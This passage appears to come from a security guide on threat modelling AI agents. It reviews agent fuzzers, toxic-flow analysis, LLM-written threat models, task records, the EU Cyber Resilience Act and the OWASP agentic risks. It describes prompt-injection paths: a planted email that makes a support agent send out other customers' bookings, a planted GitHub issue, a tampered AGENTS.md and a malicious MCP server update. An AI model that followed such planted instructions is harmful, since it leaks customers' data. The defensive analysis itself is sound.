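Of the 365 flaws ChainFuzzer found, 302 needed more than one tool, so testing each tool separately would have missed most of them. ChainFuzzer found about ten times as many flaws as AgentFuzz, but the totals aren't directly comparable because the two programs were tested on partly different agents and ChainFuzzer used almost nine times as many tokens on each. In 225 cases, the attacker is the user who types the request. These flaws matter for an agent on a public website but not for one on a developer's own laptop.

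The other 140 cases start with outside content, but ChainFuzzer still writes the user's request and specifies which tools to use and in what order. In a real attack, the victim writes the request. ChainFuzzer shows that a chain can do harm, but a threat modeller still has to judge whether an ordinary request would start it.

Fuzzers can also test MCP servers. *VIPER-MCP* (Sun, Kang and colleagues, 2026) searched 39,884 server repositories and confirmed 106 previously unknown flaws, 67 of which have CVE numbers. In a comparison, the program raised no false alarms and missed 7.7 per cent of the flaws, while two existing scanners missed between 63.8 and 73.1 per cent. It covers only three types of flaw in a server's tools and excludes logins and deployment settings, so it would not have found the attacks in which OX Security put its own commands into an MCP configuration.

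All these programs depend on someone's list of what counts as dangerous. LLMSmith missed 16 flaws because its list contained only three functions. The fuzzer in *Autonomy Comes with Costs*, which looks for requests that exhaust an agent's resources, found 36 flaws in 16 of 20 agents. The programming language can matter as much as the list. In *Auditing MCP Servers for Over-Privileged Tool Capabilities* (2026), a scanner that read code detected both vulnerable Python servers in a test set but none of the seven vulnerable JavaScript ones. The project's other scanner, which ran the servers, detected all nine.

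### Combinations of connected tools

Invariant Labs (2025), a research group at Snyk, introduced toxic-flow analysis to find tools that are dangerous only in combination. Its program labels each connected tool by how far its content can be trusted, how sensitive its data is, and whether it can send data out. It then maps the possible sequences of tools and warns about those that could leak data. This automates Willison's test for the lethal trifecta. In the group's example, an agent reads a planted GitHub issue and then leaks private data from a repository.

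An agent with 20 tools has 2²⁰ combinations of tools, or more than a million. But to check for data theft, the program only needs to consider combinations of one tool from each of Willison's three groups. Suppose four of the ticket company's tools bring in outside text, three read private data and five can send data out. That gives 4 × 3 × 5 = 60 dangerous combinations. Removing one of the five outgoing tools still leaves 48, so the company has to remove or restrict a whole group to get rid of the risk.

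The method is less informative for a coding agent, because a shell alone can read private files, fetch web pages and send data out, so the program would correctly warn about nearly every coding agent. The results also depend on accurate tool labels. A malicious server can describe a tool as a harmless calculator, and a program that relies on the description will mislabel the tool.

Invariant Labs did not publish an evaluation with its announcement, so there is no count of true and false warnings to compare with the fuzzers'. Thoughtworks' *Toxic flow analysis for AI* (2026) calls the method a primary technique for examining agents but rates it "Assess", the consultancy's label for techniques worth exploring.

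Snyk now includes the analysis in a scanner called Agent Scan, which finds the agents, MCP servers and skills on a computer. Agent Scan has to start a local server to get its tool descriptions, which runs whatever command the configuration contains. Scanning a malicious configuration can therefore carry out the attack. Agent Scan shows each command and asks for approval before running it, but in a CI pipeline the user has to turn this prompt off. Snyk recommends scanning untrusted configurations in a sandbox.

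### Threat models written by a language model

In 2025 OpenAI began testing Aardvark, an agent that looks for flaws in code, with a small group of customers. It renamed the product Codex Security and released a preview in March 2026. OpenAI's *FAQ* describes four stages:

1. A language model summarises the repository's structure and entry points, and writes a threat model.
2. Codex Security searches the code and its history for flaws, using the threat model to decide what matters.
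3. It tries to reproduce each likely flaw in an isolated container and records the result.
4. It proposes a patch for a person to review.

The threat model can be short. An example in OpenAI's *Improving the threat model* describes a public service for account changes, lists the service's inputs and the internal services it relies on, and marks login checks and file uploads for particular attention. Users can edit the threat model, and OpenAI advises doing so first if the findings seem wrong.

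OpenAI's *Codex Security now in research preview* reports 792 critical and 10,561 high-severity findings from 1.2 million commits over 30 days. OpenAI says the false-positive rate fell by more than half during the trial but does not give the rate, which could still be nearly 40 per cent if it began at 80. The 14 CVE numbers OpenAI lists for flaws in open-source projects are better evidence because outsiders can check them.

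OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026) reports that by June human reviewers had marked more than 70,000 findings as fixed, and software had judged over 500,000 more to be fixed. The human reviewers' count is more convincing, because a finding can also disappear when somebody deletes or rewrites the code for another reason. But a reviewer marking a finding as fixed doesn't prove that an attacker could have used the flaw.

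An attacker might also want to change the threat model itself. A third-party site has a copy of what appears to be OpenAI's own skill for writing threat models, *Security Threat Model*. Its instructions allow a detailed enough AGENTS.md to serve as the threat model, which the agent should adopt without adding anything. If the current product works this way, anyone who gets a change to AGENTS.md merged could describe issue text as trusted and steer the search away from it. The ticket company should keep its threat model in a separate file that only a few people can approve changes to.

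### Comparisons with experts

Researchers usually judge a machine-written threat model by comparing it with an expert's, according to *Validating Threat Modeling Results with the Help of Vulnerable Test Applications* (2026). But experts overlook threats too, so a real threat that only the machine found would count as a mistake. The paper instead uses deliberately vulnerable applications, whose flaws are known in advance. These applications are often public, however, so a language model may have been trained on descriptions of their flaws.

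Pourhanifeh, AbdulGhaffar and Matrawy (2026), in *Threat Modelling using Domain-Adapted Language Models*, had language models sort threats to 5G networks into STRIDE's six categories. Larger models usually did better, but not always, and not by enough to make them reliable. Training on telecoms or security texts did not always help. This is weak evidence against a product like Codex Security, because it can read code and test whether suspected flaws are real, and because sorting threats into categories is a small part of threat modelling.

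*Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems* (2026) applies three threat-modelling techniques to one system that uses generative AI. All three identified the same two processes as targets for denial of service, but they covered supply chains and agents with too much power only partly or not at all. A program that automates one of these techniques will probably have the same gaps. The research used to test such programs is also uneven. *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026) examined 22 studies with public code or data and found that most concerned attacks through prompts, memory and tools on a single agent. Fewer covered attacks that persist or develop over a long time.

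### Paths that leave the scanned system

Three of the attack paths from earlier cases show what these programs can miss even when they work as intended.

A remote MCP server runs on someone else's computer, so Agent Scan can read its tool descriptions but not its code. If the owner changes only the code, a second scan will give the same result as the first. Companies can schedule regular scans, but these can detect only changes that appear in the descriptions.

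TITO and the cloud version of Codex Security both start from a repository, so neither would have found the AGENTS.md file in a customer's Downloads folder, which was outside any repository under review. Agent Scan examines the laptop and could have found the "project-tools" server that the file instructed Codex to add. But starting that server for the scan would have installed the malicious package, unless the user read the command and refused.

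Tokens in another team's pipeline are harder still. Suppose the ticket company's mobile team once needed to publish the ticket-checking package, and its pipeline still has a token that can do so. A scan of the package's repository would not reveal that token. Even a scan of the mobile team's repository might show only the token's name, because npm keeps the record of what the token can publish. Cline had a similar problem, since a nightly token's name would not have shown that it could also publish production releases. Somebody has to get a list of valid tokens from the registry and find out which team holds each one.

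### Whether people still need to trace paths

Leath and Huang write that with TITO in the pipeline there is "no threat model document to update by hand". This may be true of the data flows inside a repository, but they also say that TITO covers only the lowest three of MAESTRO's seven layers. OpenAI is more modest in its FAQ, which says that Codex Security does not replace manual security review or existing code scanners. Its *Scaling cyber defenders with Daybreak* advises teams to update the threat model as the system changes.

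People may well have less and less of this work to do. No team could have read the 39,884 repositories that Sun and colleagues searched, and language models are improving quickly. The three blind spots also come mostly from a lack of access. A capable agent that could read every team's pipelines, the registry's token list and the developers' laptops might connect all of them.

But that agent would be an attractive target. LiteLLM's attackers got in through a security scanner that could read a publishing token. TITO's published instructions refer to it by a version tag, which its owner can move to different code, and Agent Scan's instructions fetch the latest release. The ticket company should pin both. Local Codex Security scans run with the user's permissions and don't pause for approval, so OpenAI advises removing unrelated credentials first.

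Even with more access, a program also couldn't determine which outcomes matter to the company. A taint tracker handles a refund as an ordinary database update, and only someone who knows the business would list it as a sink. The ticket company should therefore keep drawing the diagram and choosing the harms itself, and use programs to search the code for paths to those harms. It can test these programs on a copy of the support agent with its original permissions. If a scanner misses the path from a planted email to other customers' bookings, its clean report on the next agent is very weak evidence that the agent is safe.

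## Turning an attack path into a task with an owner

To get an attack path closed, a threat modeller has to turn it into a task that a particular team can finish and somebody else can check. Tracing the path correctly doesn't by itself make the system less exposed. OpenClaw's threat model has listed a sandbox for skills as an urgent task since February, but the task has no owner or date.

### What a task record contains

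A usable task record has eight parts: the attack path, the link to break, the component that has to change, the owner, the change, a test, a date, and the person who accepts any remaining risk. The test has to fail before the change and pass after it.

The ticket company's support agent needs two such records. In Path A, a customer plants an email that makes the agent send out other customers' bookings. In Path B, a malicious update to the MCP server copies the database.

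| Part | Path B, the malicious update | Path A, the planted email |
|---|---|---|
| Path | Server update → MCP server → database records → network | Customer's email → model → database lookup → outgoing email |
| Link to break | The company installs an update that nobody has reviewed | The agent sends its own replies |
| Component | The MCP server's package and the command that starts it | The agent's mail account |
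| Owner | Platform team | Support tools team |
| Change | Install the server from a lock file, start only that copy, and review every update | Remove the account's right to send mail outside the company, and save replies as drafts |
| Test | Offer a newer version that creates an empty file, then restart the agent; the file must not appear | Send a message from the agent's account to an outside test address; it must not arrive |
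| Date | 11 December 2026 | 29 January 2027 |
| Remaining risk | A reviewer approves a malicious version | An employee sends a draft without reading it |
| Who accepts it | Chief technology officer, until 31 March 2027 | Head of customer support, until 30 June 2027 |

The owner has to be able to make the change. The security engineer who found the path usually can't alter the mail system, so they would only pass the task on. If a change needs two teams, two records are better than one, because with a single record each team might wait for the other.

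Neither test involves the language model. If the tester sent a planted email instead and the model ignored it, the test would pass even though nobody had changed the mail account, and it might fail again after the next model update. Sending a message directly from the account gives the same result every time and checks the link that the record is meant to break.

The tester should run each test both before and after the change. If a mistyped address already keeps the outside message from arriving, its absence afterwards doesn't show that the change worked. Cline's check for remaining npm tokens had a similar flaw. The tester also has to confirm that the agent can still do its job, since deleting the mail account would also pass the test. The team can then add both the attack test and the job check to the CI pipeline, so a later change can't reopen the path unnoticed.

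The person who accepts the remaining risk should be accountable for any resulting loss. The task's owner is a poor choice because they want to close the task. The acceptance also needs an end date, or a temporary exception will become permanent.

### Which task comes first

When the company compared its two controls by probability alone, barring outside mail came far ahead of pinning the MCP server. That comparison treated the two leaks as equally bad. But Path A exposes only the customers whom the agent looks up for one reply, while Path B exposes the whole database. Suppose the company decides that a leak through Path B would cost 20 times as much. If a leak through Path A counts as a loss of 1, the expected losses are:

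- Path A: 0.20 × 1 = 0.20
- Path B: 0.018 × 20 = 0.36

| Control | Path A | Path B | Total | Loss removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.56 | 0 |
| Pin the MCP server | 0.20 | 0.09 | 0.29 | 0.27 |
| Bar outside mail | 0 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.20 |
| Both | 0 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.47 |

Pinning now comes first because it removes 0.27 of expected loss, compared with 0.20 for barring outside mail. The company can add expected losses directly, whereas it had to correct for double-counting when it combined the probabilities.

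The new order is fairly fragile. Pinning lowers the probability of Path B by 0.0135, so it comes first only if a leak through Path B does at least 0.20 ÷ 0.0135, or about 15 times, as much damage as one through Path A. The figure for Path A is for a single planted email. Two in a year would raise its expected loss to 0.40 and put barring outside mail first again. A single attacker who rehearsed against the mail filter could have the same effect. But if a newer model followed planted instructions only one time in ten, the expected loss from Path A would fall to 0.025.

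When two tasks are this close, the work they require can decide the order. Pinning one server might take a day. Barring outside mail means an employee has to send every reply from then on, so its record has the later date.

The comparison also covers only the controls somebody thought of. For example, the company could limit where the MCP server may send data. If this cut the chance of the last step in Path B from 0.9 to 0.1, it would remove 0.32 without pinning. The platform team would first need to find out which addresses the server needs, so pinning is still the sensible place to start. The chief technology officer accepts the remaining risk only until the end of March, to give the team time to set that limit.

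Expected loss is a weaker guide when a loss could be very large. A leak that would put the company out of business is worse than 20 survivable leaks with the same total cost. The company may reasonably close the path to such a leak first, even if other paths have a higher expected loss.

Likelihood estimates also go out of date. The UK AI Security Institute tested whether AI models could take over a simulated company network (*GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*, December 2026). Both OpenAI models succeeded in every completed run, GPT-6.2 Astra at a median cost of $168. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had never succeeded. A real company would be harder to attack, because the models' safeguards were off, the network had no active defenders, and a set-up error gave the models extra access. But analysts often rate an attack as unlikely because it would take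 a skilled person weeks, and that reason gets weaker as AI attacks get cheaper. Each likelihood in a record should be dated, and the team should revisit it when a much more capable model comes out.

### When the flaw is in someone else's software

The ticket company can finish both of these tasks by itself. In many of the earlier cases, though, the flaw was in an SDK, a marketplace or a package registry, and the company can't give Anthropic or GitHub a task with a deadline. The owner in those cases should be the team that uses the component and could remove it. For an indirect dependency, such as LiteLLM inside CrewAI, the owner should be the team that runs the finished application.

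The owner has four possible responses:

| Response | When it makes sense | Example | The owner's task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fix upstream | The maintainer accepts the flaw and is working on it | Codex installing the wrong commit of a plugin | Report the flaw, install the fix, and run the test on the new version |
| Contain locally | The maintainer refuses or is slow, and the company can block a link itself | The MCP SDKs running any configured command | Reject web requests that specify a local server |
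| Replace | The maintainer has stopped fixing the product | Gemini CLI, which Google is retiring | Move users to another agent by a set date |
| Accept | The attack needs a condition that the company can rule out | Copilot's missing commit check, if every approved plugin is on GitHub | Write the condition down and check regularly that it still holds |

It usually makes sense to report a flaw and contain it at the same time. GitHub took almost four months to stop npm from trusting reused repository names, and most of Wang and colleagues' reports about AI workflows were still unanswered when they wrote their paper. The record should therefore include a date when the team will stop waiting and contain or replace the component.

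An upstream fix is still worth asking for because it can protect every user at once, as GitHub's change to its build cache did.

Sometimes the maintainer disagrees that there is anything to fix, as Anthropic did with the MCP SDKs. A company that uses the SDKs doesn't have to settle that argument. If the launcher won't change this quarter, only the company's own team can close the attack path by then.

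The test is especially useful for an upstream fix, because the release notes may not mention the fix, as happened when Claude Code fixed the plugin flaw.

### What the Cyber Resilience Act requires

For some products, EU law now determines who has to act. The Cyber Resilience Act, which entered into force in December 2024, covers hardware and software that can connect to a device or network. Manufacturers have had to report certain flaws and incidents since 11 September 2026, as NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* explains. The main design and maintenance duties begin on 11 December 2027, according to *EU Cyber Resilience Act*, the law firm Addleshaw Goddard's summary of the European Commission's final guidance.

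The reporting duty covers severe incidents and "actively exploited" vulnerabilities. *The Cyber Resilience Act*, cyberresilienceact.eu's unofficial copy of the law, defines a vulnerability as actively exploited if there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used it without the system owner's permission. Plugin4Shell would not have met this definition when AIR published it, because nobody knew of a real attack. A manufacturer that learns of a serious flaw from researchers may therefore have nothing to report yet.

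Suppose the ticket company sells theatres an app and learns at 9 a.m. on a Monday that attackers are exploiting a flaw in it. Under the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act*, it must send an early warning by 9 a.m. on Tuesday and a full notification by 9 a.m. on Thursday. The final report is due 14 days after a fix or workaround becomes available or, for a severe incident, a month after the full notification. The company files these reports on a platform run by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The platform opened on the day the reporting duty began, but without a way to make voluntary reports, according to cyberresilienceact.eu's *With Reporting Due on 11 September 2026, ENISA's Single Reporting Platform* (2026).

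If the flaw is in a library that the company did not write, NCSC Ireland tells the manufacturer of the final product to report it once the manufacturer confirms that the flaw affects its product. But under the Commission's guidance, as Addleshaw Goddard summarises it, the manufacturer has to report only if the flaw is exploitable in its own product and someone has exploited it there. A manufacturer that knows only of attacks on other products could ask its national authority which reading applies.

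The Act's wider rules on third-party components take effect in December 2027. Manufacturers will then have to handle flaws in the components they use. They will also have to report each flaw to the component's maintainer, unless the maintainer already knows about it or no longer exists. DLA Piper, another law firm, adds that manufacturers must choose components carefully so that these do not compromise the product. Products that reached the market before December 2027 are exempt from the design rules, but the reporting duty already applies to them if they are still on sale.

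The Act will not cover everything the ticket company runs. Software that users install is in scope, but a website they only visit is generally not, unless it supports such a product. The support agent runs on the company's servers and customers reach it by email, so it is probably not a product under the Act. The ticket-checking package is harder to classify. Theatres install it, but the Act can apply to free software only if the company supplies it in the course of a commercial activity. According to ENISA's *Single Reporting Platform (SRP)*, organisations that support open-source projects will also have to report once their own duty begins.

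The Act defines cybersecurity risk as a combination of the size of a loss and its likelihood, so a company that already calculates expected losses has a start on the risk assessment it will need in 2027. The 24-hour deadline applies sooner, and a company that first has to find out which team owns a library may use up most of that time.

### OWASP's ten risks and an audit standard

Companies that the Act doesn't cover may still have customers who want evidence that an agent is safe. In December 2025, the security non-profit OWASP published *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025), which lists the ten main risks and gives incidents for six of them. The last column below shows how many requirements in the audit standard AIUC-1 deal directly with each risk.

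| Risk | What goes wrong | OWASP's example | Requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASI01 Agent Goal Hijack | Planted text changes what the agent is trying to do | EchoLeak | 6 |
| ASI02 Tool Misuse and Exploitation | The agent uses a legitimate tool to do harm | Amazon Q | 6 |
| ASI03 Identity and Privilege Abuse | Leaked credentials let the agent exceed its role | None | 5 |
| ASI04 Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities | Someone poisons a component that the agent loads | GitHub MCP exploit | 3 |
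| ASI05 Unexpected Code Execution | A request in ordinary language ends up running code | AutoGPT | 5 |
| ASI06 Memory and Context Poisoning | Planted text changes the agent's later behaviour | Gemini memory attack | 6 |
| ASI07 Insecure Inter-Agent Communication | Forged messages misdirect other agents | None | 4 |
| ASI08 Cascading Failures | A false signal spreads through automated steps | None | 7 |
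| ASI09 Human-Agent Trust Exploitation | A convincing explanation gets a person to approve something harmful | None | 7 |
| ASI10 Rogue Agents | The agent acts on its own against its purpose | Replit | 6 |

The list names kinds of failure, so one attack path can need several labels. Path A involves ASI01 when the model follows the email and ASI02 when the agent sends its reply. Path B starts with ASI04. The labels help a team look up known defences, but they don't show the order of the steps, which the team needs to know to choose which step to block.

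AIUC-1 comes from a start-up, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company. It has about 50 requirements, each with a list of the evidence a company must show an auditor. Every audit includes "core" evidence by default, but "supplemental" evidence only if the company opts in. A certificate lasts a year, with new technical tests every quarter.

In May 2026 OWASP published a crosswalk, a table that maps its ten risks to these requirements and back. OWASP's *AIUC-1* (2026) also reports eight areas where the standard may need new or broader requirements. Schneider quotes the crosswalk's main warning, that it "identifies relevance, not sufficiency", meaning that a company can meet every requirement listed for a risk and still have an open attack path.

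The ticket company's two tasks illustrate the warning. Barring outside mail fits a core requirement well. The auditor asks for a configuration that shows which services the agent may reach, and the restricted mail account would appear there. Pinning fits badly. The crosswalk offers three requirements for supply chain risk:

- E006 is a check on suppliers, but Schneider points out that it covers the providers of models and not the authors of MCP servers.
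- E009 concerns monitoring third parties' access.
- B008 concerns protecting the environment where the agent runs.

None of these requires the company to pin the server, and OWASP listed pinning among the eight gaps. AIUC has since added an item about detecting unapproved changes to a tool's definition, but it is supplemental and wouldn't detect a change to the server's code that left the definition the same. So by default the audit would require the control that removes 0.20 of expected loss but not pinning, which removes 0.27.

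Schneider therefore keeps the attack tree as the main record and derives the audit evidence from it. He marks a control like pinning as a "compensating control" and writes the attack path beside it as the reason. Otherwise, someone who later tidies up the controls to match the standard may remove the control.

He reports that the July 2026 version of the standard at least partly addressed all eight gaps, though often only with supplemental evidence. It still did not cover a kill switch for a compromised agent, protection against someone resending an old message between agents, or monitoring for abnormal spending. The standard changes every quarter, and the crosswalk still cites a requirement that AIUC has retired, so a company has to check each requirement against the current version before putting it in a record.

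The certificate's independence is another concern. Zeltser notes in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that AIUC wrote the standard, runs the technical tests, accredits the auditors, and sells insurance that depends on certification. The agent's seller also picks the auditor and decides what counts as the agent. AIUC's founders reply that it would lose money if certified agents failed, because it insures them. That gives AIUC an incentive to be strict, but its strength depends on how much insurance AIUC sells. Zeltser advises buyers to find out which agent, tools and model versions the audit covered. A certificate for the support agent would mean little to a customer if the audit had left out its MCP server.

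### Where fixes are plentiful and where they are scarce

A team that has chosen a link still needs a control that works there. Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues (2026), in *Agents of Chaos*, reviewed 98 sources on attacks against agents and found 284 distinct attacks and 452 safeguards. Most of the safeguards try to stop an attack before it succeeds:

| Type of safeguard | Examples | Number | Share |
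|---|---|---|---|
| Preventive | Lists of permitted tools, pinning | 247 | 54.6% |
| Detective | Scanners, monitoring of tool calls | 141 | 31.2% |
| Containment | Sandboxes, limited credentials, human approval | 48 | 10.6% |
| Corrective | Clearing poisoned memory, going back to an older dependency | 14 | 3.1% |
| Recovery | Revoking access, notifying users | 2 | 0.4% |

The study also recorded 660 cases in which a source proposed a particular safeguard against a particular attack. Only 278 of these pairs came with a direct test, and the protection was strong in 32, partial in 107 and limited in 139. A team that picks a safeguard from the literature therefore has about a one in twenty chance of finding a test that showed strong protection against the attack it is worried about. This is a good reason to include a test in every task record.

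The counts are imprecise. Two people coded the sources independently, then settled their differences. One had recorded 412 safeguards and the other 218, and only 172 of these matched. They agreed on the type of safeguard in about 69 per cent of cases. The boundary between types is also unclear, since the researchers describe audit logs as detective in one passage and audit trails as part of recovery in another. More careful sorting might move a few safeguards into recovery, but it would hardly close the gap of 247 to 2.

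Researchers who write about agents may see no need to explain ordinary recovery steps, since companies have replaced stolen passwords and restored backups for decades. The gap matters more for problems particular to agents, such as finding every note that a planted instruction has left in an agent's memory, and for attacks that persist, such as the settings change made by the planted AGENTS.md file.

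The ticket company should therefore write a third record, for the case where Path B succeeds anyway. The platform team would have to replace the MCP server's database login within an hour of an alarm. To test this, the team replaces the login on a quiet morning, checks that the database rejects the old one, and confirms that the agent can still look up a booking. The team will probably take longer than an hour until someone has written the procedure down, so this test also fails before the change.

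### Evidence that threat modelling works

Threat modelling is worthwhile only if it finds real threats and leads to fixes. *A Descriptive Study of Microsoft's Threat Modeling Technique* (Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen, 2015) measured how well 57 master's students found threats with STRIDE. About 81 per cent of the threats they listed were correct, but they found only about 36 per cent of the threats in the researchers' reference list. They produced about 1.8 correct threats an hour.

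A threat on such a list is therefore usually worth investigating, but a short list is poor evidence that a system is safe. Two teams that each found 36 per cent of the threats would together find about 59 per cent if their misses were unrelated, but in practice both would probably overlook the same difficult threats. The study tested students on systems that were not AI agents, and experienced analysts may do better.

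In *The Battle for New York* (2018), Stevens and colleagues taught threat modelling to 25 professionals at New York City Cyber Command, which defends the city's computer systems. Thirty days later, 20 of them were using it regularly in their work without further prompting. After 120 days, the defences they had designed had blocked 541 intrusion attempts, prevented the hijacking of five privileged accounts, and dealt with three vulnerabilities in public-facing servers.

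This is better evidence for task records than a count of threats would be, because the staff's plans led to measurable changes. But it comes from a case study of one organisation with no comparison group. Some of those intrusion attempts might have failed anyway, and staff might also have found the server flaws if they had spent the same hours on ordinary maintenance.

Schneider cites a 2024 study by Broccia and colleagues in which users understood attack trees with defences marked on them and found them useful. Such a tree is therefore a reasonable way to explain an attack path to the team that has to block it, though the study doesn't show that the team will do so.

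Neither the STRIDE study nor the New York study measured what share of findings was fixed, and OpenClaw's unfinished recommendations are not encouraging. The ticket company can get better evidence about itself by counting, six months after a review, how many records have a test that failed before the change and passes now, how many are past their date, and how many accepted risks have expired without another review.
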